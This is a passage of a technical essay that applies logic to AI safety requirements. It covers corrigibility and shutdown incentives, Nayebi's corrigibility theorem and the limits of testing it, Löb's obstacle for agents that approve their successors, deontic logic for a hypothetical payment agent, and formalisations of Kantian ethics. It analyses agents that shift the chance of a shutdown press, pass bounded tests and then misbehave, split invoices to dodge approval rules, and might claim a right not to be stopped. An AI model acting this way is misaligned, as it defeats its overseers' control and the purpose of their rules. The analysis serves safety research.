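The formula has the same form as the one about stopping every agent down a delegation chain, so first-order logic fails for the same reason, and a flag that passes from creator to creation can again serve as a witness. The least fixpoint would also require every line of successors to end. If every line does end, there is only one fixpoint, so the choice between least and greatest makes no difference.

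Stating the requirement doesn't give an agent a reason to meet it. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if nobody presses its shutdown button, and c for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50%. The agent could use a trick that lowers this chance to 10% but also reduces the 10 to 9. It expects 5 + 0.5c without the trick and 8.1 + 0.1c with it, so it prefers the trick if c is below 7.75. It prefers a similar trick that raises the chance to 90% if c is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove that, in general, values of c that are too low or too high cause these problems. In this example, c = 10 avoids both.

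They were sceptical of simply adding a penalty for creating agents without shutdown buttons, since the agent would still gain by finding a loophole in its wording. They knew of no utility function that met all their conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes that when an agent accepts a change to its goal, it should receive the reward it predicted it would get if it could prevent the change without penalty, so that it loses nothing by accepting. A modified version extends this to any agents that the original agent creates.

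### What Nayebi's theorem guarantees

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, models an assistant and a human who interact for T rounds. In each round, the assistant can act, shut itself off, or propose an action and wait for approval. One possible action is to create a sub-agent. The definition of corrigibility has four clauses:

- C1: the assistant shuts down on request;
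- C2: it doesn't interfere with the off switch or erode human control;
- C3: every sub-agent it creates satisfies C1–C3 in all future rounds;
- C4: within these limits, it pursues its task.

C3 refers to itself, just as Soares and colleagues' definition does.

Nayebi's assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward it for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can't make up for a violation. An assistant that perfectly maximises the sum asks for approval before every action.

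For an assistant that has learned its utilities imperfectly, Nayebi bounds the probability that it ever bypasses approval, lies or causes an avoidable side effect. The bound is

εK(1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹)

where ε combines the errors in learning and planning, K depends on the weights, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, the sum in brackets is about 73,000, so the bound is informative only if εK is below 1/73,000. The sum grows more slowly for larger γ, but choosing suitable weights satisfies the theorem's conditions only if γ is below 1/3. Otherwise the designer also has to clip the rewards.

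The theorem also assumes that every sub-agent inherits the five utilities unchanged. It doesn't show that an agent free to choose would pass them on.

An attacker might overwrite the utilities, so Nayebi also asks whether an algorithm can determine if an arbitrary agent will ever violate corrigibility. No algorithm can do this for every agent and environment. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P in the background and violates corrigibility if and only if P halts, so such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

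The check becomes feasible if the verifier looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. It simulates the agent many times, with random noise added to each result to protect private data, and passes the agent if the measured violation rate is below a quarter. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, although Nayebi presents this as a test for agents with no chance of a violation. Even without the noise, a company would need about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. A sub-agent that starts to misbehave one step after the limit passes any such test.

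### Gates for new versions

Suppose the company installs a program, V, that decides whether a new version may replace the current agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if V always reaches a decision, it can't accept exactly the versions that are improvements. Suppose the current agent fails at some task. A new version, q, can run a copy of V on q's own code, then fail at the task if V accepts q and succeed if V rejects it, so V is wrong either way.

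Tossing coins doesn't help, because a program could simulate every sequence of tosses and choose the likelier answer. V can correctly judge how new versions perform within a time limit, but Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this measured score rises every time while the true score falls.

A gate can still reject every bad version if it may also reject some good ones. For instance, it could accept only versions that come with a proof of safety, since checking a given proof always terminates. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that self-modifying programs supply such proofs. If the new version will judge its own successors in the same way, the company relies on the principle "everything my successor proves safe is safe".

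### Provability and truth

First-order arithmetic can express what a system proves. Each sentence φ gets a number ⌜φ⌝, and each proof gets a number too. Checking whether a number encodes a proof of φ is a calculation, so arithmetic has a formula for it. Prov(⌜φ⌝) means that some number encodes a proof of φ.

Truth, by contrast, cannot be defined within arithmetic. By Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states formally, arithmetic has no formula True(x) such that True(⌜φ⌝) holds exactly when φ is true, for every sentence φ of arithmetic. If the formula existed, some sentence λ would be equivalent to ¬True(⌜λ⌝), because a sentence can refer to its own number by describing how to calculate it. Then λ would be true exactly if it were not true.

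Second-order arithmetic can define truth for first-order arithmetic:

∃X [ Rules(X) ∧ X(⌜φ⌝) ]

Here Rules(X) requires the following of a set X of sentences:

- an equation between numbers is in X if and only if both sides have the same value;
- ¬φ is in X if and only if φ isn't;
- φ ∧ ψ is in X if and only if both φ and ψ are;
- ∀x φ(x) is in X if and only if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on all are.

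Each rule determines whether a sentence is in the set based on simpler sentences, so the set of true sentences is the only one that obeys every rule. This set is a witness, and no first-order formula of arithmetic can define it.

Tarski's argument also applies to second-order arithmetic, which can't define truth for its own sentences. Third-order arithmetic can define truth for second-order sentences but not for its own, and the same holds at each higher order.

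The company may not need a general definition of truth. "Everything my successor proves safe is safe" concerns a single predicate:

∀x (Prov(⌜Safe(x)⌝) → Safe(x))

If Safe is a first-order formula of arithmetic, then the principle "whatever my successor proves safe is safe" can be stated as one too. The broader principle "everything my successor proves is true" needs a truth predicate. However, even the narrower principle is hard to prove.

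### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T proves Prov(⌜φ⌝) → φ, then T proves φ.

In other words, T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction: if T proves its own consistency, T is inconsistent. One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's:

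1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove φ.
3. If T doesn't prove φ, adding ¬φ can't lead to a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system is inconsistent. So ¬φ contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

### The obstacle for agents that approve their successors

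In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for agents that approve successors of the same design. They called such agents "tiling", because the design repeats as tiles do across a floor. Suppose the payment agent and its successor both act only when they have a proof in T that the action is safe. The payment agent can't predict everything its successor will do, so it needs a general argument:

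1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So everything the successor does is safe.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 only for actions that it already proves safe. The payment agent would therefore have to examine every possible action in advance and would gain nothing from the general argument. For example, if b is a payment to a fraudster and T is reliable, then T doesn't prove that b is safe, so step 2 is true for b, but T can't prove it.

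Moving to higher-order logic doesn't remove the obstacle, because Löb's theorem also applies to its proof systems. The payment agent could give its successor a weaker system, whose reliability T can prove. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker one, so the agents would lose reasoning power with each generation.

Limiting the length of proofs helps little. For any fixed limit, T can prove that an action is safe if its safety has a proof within the limit, but the obvious method is to check every proof up to that length. A general argument that covers all limits runs into a bounded form of Löb's theorem, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses to study programs that read each other's code. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014), however, describes proof-based agents that avoid the obstacle and can approve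 similar successors if they can prove that their environment has certain basic properties.

### Reflection in HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, got round the obstacle by making a stronger assumption outside the system than inside it. They worked in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic, and distinguished "outer HOL", in which they proved theorems, from "inner HOL", a copy of the logic that they described within it. Their method combines three things:

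1. An earlier theorem shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL.
2. An assumption about infinite sets provides such a model. It states that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size too large to reach from smaller sets by collecting all their subsets or by uniting fewer than that many of them.
3. For a given sentence φ, a program proves that φ means the same in this model as in outer HOL.

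Therefore, if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem because inner HOL's proofs can't use the assumption about the cardinal.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. If every new version has to keep the same replacement mechanism, people need to establish only once that the proof checker works and that its logic is reliable. The company could manage the payment agent the same way, so the agent would never have to justify trust in its own reasoning.

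The problem becomes harder if new versions may change the mechanism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely through t updates. Let L(t) mean that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. The mechanism installs v only with a proof of ∀t (L(t) → Safe(t, v)). Fallenstein and Kumar show that if such a proof exists, then

∀t (L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v))

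is true. Suppose the company wants safety through three updates and assumes three of these cardinals. Any version that the mechanism accepts is then safe through two further updates, and two are all that remain. The proof about that version can use the same theorem, with two cardinals for the one update that remains after it. The numbers of cardinals and of updates fall together, so the versions don't need weaker and weaker proof systems.

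To cover any number of updates, the company has to assume L(t) for every t. This assumption is consistent if there is a Mahlo cardinal, which is larger still. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can't prove that any of these cardinals exist. But set theorists routinely use such assumptions, and a mistake in the definition of Safe seems much more likely to cause trouble.

Fallenstein and Kumar automated the method with about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script, but left building a self-modifying system to future work. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by Fallenstein's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that the work met difficulties that were not obvious from the earlier theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, its use of variables that stand for types.

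In the theorem prover Milawa, the condition for replacing the proof checker involves only provability. Someone must first prove that every theorem provable with the new checker is also provable with the old one. A new checker may therefore accept shorter proofs, but it can never prove a new theorem.

### Trust without proof

Most agents act on probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches theorems for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, so they respond to each situation with the action they would have wanted to commit to in advance.

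If such an agent chooses all its responses in a single calculation and its utility depends only on its outward behaviour, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, because some policy without the modification behaves identically. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust its later decisions.

An agent that chooses each response separately has to trust its other responses, and it can go wrong. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red and gets $5, so it would benefit from modifying itself. The theorem for such agents relies on the assumption that this never happens. Demski and colleagues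 call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with weaker ones.

These theorems concern whether an agent wants to change itself, so they would apply equally to an agent with a harmful goal. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also drops exact self-verification and requires only that an agent can trust its successor approximately, over a limited number of steps.

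## Obligations, and principles that quantify over norms

The company also has rules for what the payment agent should do after breaking another rule. For example, if the agent pays an invoice that nobody approved, it should file an incident report. Philosophers call such duties contrary-to-duty obligations. They cause problems for deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition.

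### Standard deontic logic and Chisholm's paradox

Standard deontic logic adds one operator to propositional logic. Op means that p ought to be the case, O¬p means that p is forbidden, and ¬O¬p means that p is permitted. Besides the propositional tautologies, there are two axioms:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

A further rule makes every theorem obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* sets out the usual semantics, in which each possible world w has a set of worlds acceptable from the standpoint of w. Op is true at w if p is true in all of those worlds. There is always at least one acceptable world, so p and ¬p can't both be obligatory.

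In 1963, Roderick Chisholm presented four sentences that are consistent in English but not in this logic. Let u mean that the payment agent makes an unapproved payment, and r that it files an incident report. Chisholm's example then becomes:

1. The agent ought not to make an unapproved payment: O¬u.
2. It ought to be that if the agent makes no unapproved payment, it files no incident report: O(¬u → ¬r).
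3. If the agent makes an unapproved payment, it ought to file an incident report: u → Or.
4. The agent makes an unapproved payment: u.

By axiom K, sentences 1 and 2 give O¬r. Sentences 3 and 4 give Or, and axiom D rules out having both.

Translating the two conditional sentences in the same way doesn't help, because it makes one of the company's rules redundant. If sentence 3 becomes O(u → r), it follows from O¬u alone, and so does O(u → x) for any x, including "the agent deletes the log". If sentence 2 becomes ¬u → O¬r, it follows from u alone.

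Giving up axiom D is no better, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains. Both Or and O¬r are still derivable, and together they make everything obligatory, because anything follows from r ∧ ¬r. The logic also yields O(¬u ∧ r), which means the agent ought both to make no unapproved payment and to report having made one.

*Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) finds the same pattern in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies must process personal data lawfully, and if they have processed some unlawfully, they must erase it. Suppose a contract also obliges a company to keep data that it processed lawfully, and the company has processed some data unlawfully. When these rules and the unlawful processing were expressed in standard deontic logic, an automatic prover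 found a contradiction within a few milliseconds and also derived an obligation to kill a person named Mary.

### Conditional obligation

The usual repair is a two-place operator, O(q | p), which means that q is obligatory given p. Its semantics ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. O(q | p) is true if q is true in all the best of the worlds where p is true. An unconditional obligation Oq is O(q | p) with a tautology for p, so it is true if q is true in all the best worlds overall.

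For the payment agent, a suitable ranking is:

| Rank | Unapproved payment? | Incident report? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no |

O¬u is true because the best world has no unapproved payment. O(¬r | ¬u) is true because the best world without such a payment has no report, and O(r | u) is true because the best world with one has a report. The agent may be in the third or fourth world, so u can be true as well. The sentences are also independent. For example, swapping the last two worlds makes O(r | u) false and leaves O¬u true.

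This takes no quantifiers over sets. The language is still propositional, and its semantics translates into a first-order condition on worlds:

∀w [ (p(w) ∧ ∀v (p(v) → w ≥ v)) → q(w) ]

Here w ≥ v means that w is at least as good as v. An algorithm can determine whether any given formula is a theorem of Lennart Åqvist's system E, the weakest logic of this kind. When Benzmüller and colleagues moved the GDPR example to a version of E with quantifiers over people and data, the contradiction and the duty to kill Mary both disappeared.

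The repair leaves open what the agent ought to do once it has broken the rule. One candidate principle, factual detachment, lets us infer Or from u and O(r | u). Another, deontic detachment, lets us infer O¬r from O¬u and O(¬r | ¬u). Accepting both brings the contradiction back, since we can then derive both Or and O¬r.

Unrestricted factual detachment also has strange results. Suppose the company adds the rule "if the agent makes an unapproved payment, it ought to make a small one". An agent that is going to make such a payment would then be obliged to make a small unapproved payment, even if it could still make none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses James Forrester's 1984 version, in which a man who will kill his mother ought to kill her gently. A common solution is to allow factual detachment only when the condition is settled. The agent then has an unconditional duty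 to report the payment only once the money has left the account, and until then its duty is not to pay.

José Carmo and Andrew Jones instead distinguish two operators, one for what ought ideally to be the case and one for what ought actually to be done. The agent ideally ought to make no unapproved payment and file no report, but once it has decided to pay, it actually ought to file one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" doesn't seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which of the two obligations should guide action.

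### Can LTL express norms?

Tools for checking agents usually take rules written in LTL, the logic of "always" and "eventually" along one run. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that LTL may be unsuitable for norms. His example is an invented privacy act with three sections:

1. Collecting personal information (A) is forbidden without a court order (C).
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it (B) makes up for the illegal collection.
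3. Collecting medical information (D) is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

He translates "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens", because deontic logic usually defines permission as the absence of a prohibition, and ¬G¬A is equivalent to FA. For the second section he defines ¬A ⊗ B, which means that A never happens, or that it happens and B follows. The act becomes:

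- N1: ¬C → (¬A ⊗ B)
- N2: C → FA
- N3: G¬A → G¬D
- N4: FA → FD

Suppose the payment agent never has a court order. At step 1 it collects both personal and medical information about a supplier's staff, and at step 2 it destroys the personal information unread. N1 is true because B makes up for A. N2 is true because there is no court order. N3 is true because A happens, so its "if" part is false. N4 is true because A and D both happen. The run is therefore compliant under the formulas.

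The agent was excused for having collected personal information but was never permitted to collect it, so collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the translation is at fault. "The agent may collect data" doesn't mean that it will. They define three kinds of run in ordinary LTL:

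| Kind of run | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(C ∨ (¬C ∧ ¬A ∧ ¬D)) |
| Weakly compliant | F(¬C ∧ A) ∧ G((¬C ∧ A) → FB) ∧ G(¬C → ¬D) |
| Violating | F(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬FB))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The agent's run satisfies the last one, because D happens without a court order.

Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can separate legal runs from illegal ones, at least for this act. Governatori concedes that he has refuted only one formalisation and that the same paradox arises in standard deontic logic. He also anticipated this kind of reply. He says that somebody could work out which runs are legal and then write formulas to match, but that people would already have done the legal reasoning by then.

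The three formulas do depend on such reasoning. The act's third section mentions a permission, but the formulas mention only C, because someone noticed that a court order is the only source of that permission. If lawmakers later accept the person's consent as another source, somebody has to work out how this affects medical information. The company can make this easier by storing the permission as a separate fact, so that a change to the law alters only one definition. But LTL doesn't help anyone work out which permissions are in force under a legal text that has exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions.

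That limitation matters less for monitoring the payment agent than the vocabulary does. FB is true if the agent later destroys *some* illegally collected information, so an agent that collects two people's details and destroys only one set would count as weakly compliant. First-order temporal logic avoids this by quantifying over records. Alechina and colleagues add that B would be better written as "not read until destroyed", and that a real law would set a deadline.

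### Norms for agents that learn

Contrary-to-duty obligations also complicate training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) acknowledges that its method may not capture these obligations or conflicts between norms. In one such conflict, a driver breaks the speed limit to get a dying child to hospital. The driver has violated a norm, but there is no reason to punish them. For contrary-to-duty obligations, the paper suggests penalties that depend on how much of the set of norms the agent has violated.

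Suppose the payment agent loses 10 points in any session in which it breaks a rule, however many it breaks. After making an unapproved payment, it loses nothing more by failing to report it. If it instead loses 5 points for the payment and another 5 for failing to report it, it has a reason to report. A reward machine can apply these penalties by recording that a report is due. The paper leaves open whether agents learn to handle such cases without further help from the program that supervises them.

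Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use the reward only to describe the agent's task and put the norms in a separate formula that restricts how the agent may carry it out. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the formula. It guarantees only a local optimum, a policy that the algorithm can't improve with small changes, though a very different policy might be better.

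The formulas come from a branching-time logic with probabilities, so the company could require that the agent avoid double payments with probability at least 0.99. This condition on policies limits the risk to 1%. If a limit of this kind is used to rank all policies, no expected value can represent the ranking. In Makarova and Abbas's deontic logic, an agent ought to bring about whatever is true when it acts optimally, with "optimal" defined by expected value. The norms thus correspond to a second reward, which nobody has to write down. Makarova and Abbas give the example of a home care robot whose quickest schedule might put breakfast before the shower, when the person it looks after expects to shower first.

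An agent can satisfy every formula and still defeat the purpose of the norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) calls this norm avoidance. If payments above $10,000 need approval, the payment agent might split a $12,000 invoice into two payments of $6,000. The paper argues that methods that impose explicit norms are prone to this because the optimal behaviour under a formal norm is hard to predict. Learning from demonstrations should avoid the problem if the demonstrators don't look for loopholes. A more expressive logic wouldn't help, since the rule against splitting invoices is easy to state once somebody has thought of it.

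### Higher-order logic as a host language

LogiKEy, the framework that Benzmüller and colleagues used for the GDPR example, runs many deontic logics inside higher-order logic (HOL). A deontic formula becomes a predicate of worlds, and each operator becomes a function on such predicates. In the notation of HOL, the standard operator is

O = λp. λw. ∀v (R(w, v) → p(v))

The expression after λp is the result of applying O to any predicate p, and R(w, v) means that world v is acceptable from world w. The user can write formulas with O as usual, and the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL replaces O with its definition. A formula is valid if the resulting predicate is true of every world.

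The definition of O is higher-order because O takes a predicate as its input. But once Isabelle/HOL has replaced O in a particular formula, no quantifier over predicates is left. The claim that O(p ∧ q) is true in every world becomes

∀w ∀v (R(w, v) → (p(v) ∧ q(v)))

This is a first-order sentence. It belongs to the guarded fragment, a decidable part of first-order logic in which each quantifier is restricted by a relation such as R. The duties in standard deontic logic and system E therefore don't need HOL, though it is a convenient framework for implementing them.

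Higher-order logic is convenient here because there is no agreement on the right deontic logic. Encoding System E takes about 30 lines of code, and a user who dislikes the results can change the logic without writing a new prover. In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) applied this approach to Derek Parfit's repugnant conclusion, a puzzle from population ethics. Parfit's argument leads from plausible steps to the claim that a huge population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by denying that "better than" is transitive. Parent and Benzmüller varied the properties of the ranking and found that replacing transitivity with a weaker condition, which only forbids cycles of strictly better worlds, also removes the contradiction between accepting the steps and rejecting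 the conclusion.

A student who embedded a logic of action and time in Isabelle/HOL got no useful answers from its model finders, because that logic requires infinite models and the tools search only for finite ones.

LogiKEy also interprets HOL under a weaker semantics than the second-order formulas about delegation chains require. In this semantics, introduced by Leon Henkin, "for all sets" may range over only some sets. Anything a prover shows under it is also true under the standard semantics. A counterexample might depend on the missing sets, but only if its model is infinite.

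### Which frames make an axiom valid?

HOL is more than a convenience when people ask about a deontic logic as a whole. A frame consists of a set of worlds and the relation R, without any information about which facts are true where. A formula is valid on a frame if it is true in every world however one distributes the facts. For axiom D, this means

∀P ∀w ¬[ ∀v (R(w, v) → P(v)) ∧ ∀v (R(w, v) → ¬P(v)) ]

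Since P ranges over all sets of worlds, the condition is second-order. Here it simplifies to the first-order condition ∀w ∃v R(w, v), which means that every world has at least one acceptable world.

Not every modal formula simplifies in this way. Löb's theorem can be written as □(□p → p) → □p, where □ means "the system proves that". This formula is valid on a frame exactly when R is transitive and there is no infinite chain of worlds, each related by R to the next. As the section on termination showed, no first-order sentence can express the absence of such chains. Logicians have identified large classes of modal formulas that define first-order conditions, but Parent and Benzmüller note that nobody has developed a comparable theory for conditional obligation based on rankings.

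The position of the quantifier over sets also matters. Benzmüller and colleagues examined a principle called CV: if q is obligatory given p, and s is permitted given p, then q is still obligatory given both p and s. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that CV is true whenever the ranking of worlds is transitive. To test the converse, they assumed CV and checked whether the ranking must be transitive, and a model finder produced one that wasn't. However, their code assumes CV for only one arbitrary choice of p, q and s. Validity on a frame requires CV to be true for every choice, so the assumption should have begun with "for all p, q and s".

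The answer is the same in this case. Take three worlds x, y and z, each at least as good as itself, where x ≥ y, y ≥ z and z ≥ x, and no other comparisons hold. CV is then true for every choice of p, q and s, although the ranking isn't transitive.

### Kant's test as a quantifier over maxims

Some ethical principles quantify over norms. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims, the principles behind their actions, that they could will to be universal laws. Suppose the payment agent adopts the maxim "when cash is short, falsely promise suppliers payment by Friday to get the goods now". If everyone did this, suppliers would stop believing such promises, and acting on the maxim would no longer get the goods.

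Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, formalises this test in Isabelle/HOL, using Carmo and Jones's logic. A maxim M is a triple (C, A, G) of circumstances, act and goal. Singh defines the following:

- Person s *wills* M if, in every world where C is true, s does A.
- M is *effective* for s if, in every world, G is true exactly when s wills M.
- M is *not universalisable* if, whenever everyone wills M, it isn't effective.

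The Formula of Universal Law is then an axiom:

∀M ∀s [ WellFormed(M, s) → (NotUniversalisable(M, s) → Prohibited(M, s)) ]

A maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. If we take worlds and people as the objects, then circumstances and goals are sets of worlds, and an act is a relation between people and the worlds in which they perform it. "For every maxim" therefore quantifies over sets and relations, and this quantifier remains in the formula after Isabelle/HOL expands the definitions.

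Singh proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible, using about 100 lines of code on top of an existing library. A lie, unlike a joke, achieves its goal only if somebody believes it. The main factual assumption is that nobody believes a statement if everybody lies about it. Singh also reproduces Christine Korsgaard's argument that one may lie to a murderer who asks where the victim is, on the grounds that the murderer is lying too.

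The condition that M is well-formed is meant to exclude empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast". As printed, it requires ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) in *every* world. An ordinary "if … then" is false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so C would have to be true in every world and s would never do A. Then s doesn't will the maxim, so "everyone wills M" is false and M automatically counts as not universalisable. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, however harmless. Singh presumably meant that C holds without G in *some* world and without A(s) in some world. Until someone reruns the proofs with that condition, they are stronger evidence that HOL can state Kant's test than that this version of the test gives the right verdicts.

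### Universalisation without the quantifier

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, states the same test without quantifying over maxims. A maxim is a formula with two parts, the behaviour and its purpose. If p names the payment agent and s a supplier, the false promise is

M = For(Does(p, falsePromise(s)), HasGoods(p))

A transformation UL turns this formula into a law for everyone. It replaces the agent and any names in the purpose by variables with "for all", and the remaining names in the behaviour by variables with "there exists":

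UL(M) = ∀x (Wills(x, HasGoods(x)) → ∃y Does(x, falsePromise(y)))

In words, everyone who wants goods makes somebody a false promise. The maxim is permissible if no contradiction follows from the background knowledge and the assumption that p wills both UL(M) and M.

Three background facts are enough to prohibit the false promise: somebody else also wants goods, a promise produces goods only if its recipient believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones. Given these facts, willing UL(M) commits p to a world in which its false promise doesn't bring it the goods, while willing M commits p to a world in which it does. The same procedure prohibits murdering a rival for a job, because other people would murder the agent for the job too. It also prohibits never helping anyone, because nobody survives without help.

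| | Singh | Olson |
|---|---|---|
| A maxim is | a triple of circumstances, act and goal | a formula |
| Universalising means | supposing that everyone wills the maxim | replacing names by variables |
| Quantifiers range over | maxims, people, worlds | objects, agents, actions |
| A maxim fails if | it is ineffective when everyone wills it | willing it and its universal law is contradictory |

In Olson's system, "for every maxim" appears only in the rule that explains how to use the logic. This is enough for a company that wants to judge one maxim at a time, but the logic cannot state "every purpose has some permissible maxim", which Singh's language could.

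Permissibility is also hard to establish because, as with first-order logic in general, a program will eventually find any contradiction but can't always confirm that there is none. The result also depends on the background knowledge. Without the fact that people stop believing promises, the false promise would count as permissible.

That fact is unrealistic as stated, because one false promise somewhere doesn't destroy everyone's trust. Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few", which "for all" and "there exists" can't define. Second-order logic can define "most promises are honest" for finitely many promises, by stating that no one-to-one function maps each honest promise to a dishonest one. A realistic version of this first-order test may therefore need second-order logic or a special quantifier that expresses the same thing.

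Neither system specifies how to describe an act. Singh notes that a maxim of lying for money passes the test if it applies only to people called John Doe, since few people have that name. Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims to avoid this, but the same act might still fail when described as "murder a rival" and pass when described as "destroy a collection of cells".

### A right derived from having purposes

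The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalised this Principle of Generic Consistency in LogiKEy. Their main definitions are, slightly simplified:

- a is a purposive agent if ∃E ActsOnPurpose(a, E);
- a has a right to φ if it ideally ought to be that nobody interferes with φ(a).

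One axiom quantifies over purposes as well as agents. It states that for every purpose P and every agent a, a needs freedom and well-being in order to achieve P. The proof then follows Gewirth's argument:

1. I act for some purpose E.
2. E is good in my eyes.
3. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose at all, so they are necessarily good for me.
4. Others therefore ought not to interfere with them, which gives me a right to them.
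5. Nothing in the argument depends on who I am, so every purposive agent has this right.

The provers found and helped to fix minor problems in the argument. They confirmed that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true. Critics can still reject the step from "this is good for me" to "others ought not to interfere with it", which rests on axioms linking goodness to obligation.

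The quantifier over purposes matters less here than the quantifier over maxims does in Singh's axiom. The published proof applies the axioms to just two purposes, the arbitrary purpose E and the speaker's own freedom and well-being. A first-order version might therefore be enough, with purposes treated as objects and a predicate for which purposes are fulfilled in which worlds.

Benzmüller and colleagues mention a proposal to use Gewirth's principle to limit the impact of artificial general intelligence. For the payment agent, the principle could have the opposite effect, because the definition of a purposive agent doesn't mention human beings. If the company's formal model includes the fact that the payment agent acts on purposes, the theorem implies that the agent has a right to freedom and well-being too, and an overseer who stops it might be violating that right.

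## Whether first-order encodings remove the need

If one treats purposes as objects, Gewirth's argument can probably be stated in first-order logic. One can also treat sets, runs and strategies as objects, and set theory, whose usual axioms are first-order, describes all of them. One could therefore reasonably object that no safety requirement needs second-order or higher-order logic.

### Sets, runs and strategies as values

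Engineers already write specifications this way. TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language for concurrent systems, combines temporal logic with Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF). In ZF every value is a set, as Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, explains. Functions are values too. A run is a function that assigns a state to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a strategy is a function from histories to actions. The requirement that overseers can stop every agent down the chain becomes

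∃X ∈ P(A) [ p ∈ X ∧ ∀y ∈ X ∀z ∈ A (D(y, z) → z ∈ X) ∧ ∀y ∈ X Stoppable(y) ]

Here A is the set of agents and P(A) is the set of all its subsets. X is an ordinary first-order variable whose value is a set.

In *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?*, Lamport and Paulson distinguish functions from operators such as "the union of all the members of S". That operator can't be a function because its domain would have to contain all sets, and no set does. Lamport and Paulson don't allow quantifying over operators, which would lead to higher-order logic. They never found it necessary, since they could quantify over functions.

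Conversely, users of higher-order logic can write about sets just as conveniently. In *Set theory with types*, Paulson (2025) mentions the option of adding a type whose members obey the ZF axioms. After a series of experiments with Isabelle, Paulson concluded that higher-order logic is strong enough for most mathematics.

Hyperproperties are more awkward in TLA+, because a specification judges one run at a time. Hillel Wayne, who teaches the language, writes that you can't specify them in it. Lamport and Schneider (2021), in *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA*, get round this by putting copies of the system's own formula into the requirement. If Sys(x) describes the agent's runs, generalised noninterference becomes

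(Sys(x₁) ∧ Sys(x₂)) → ∃x₃ (Sys(x₃) ∧ Match(x₁, x₂, x₃))

where Match means that run 3 has the secret of run 1 and the public events of run 2. The quantifier here is a special temporal one. It ranges over whole sequences of values, one for each moment, so it is second-order if only moments count as objects. Lamport and Schneider found that every published hyperproperty comparing a fixed number of runs fits a pattern of this kind. Common knowledge doesn't fit, because it depends on chains of runs of any length.

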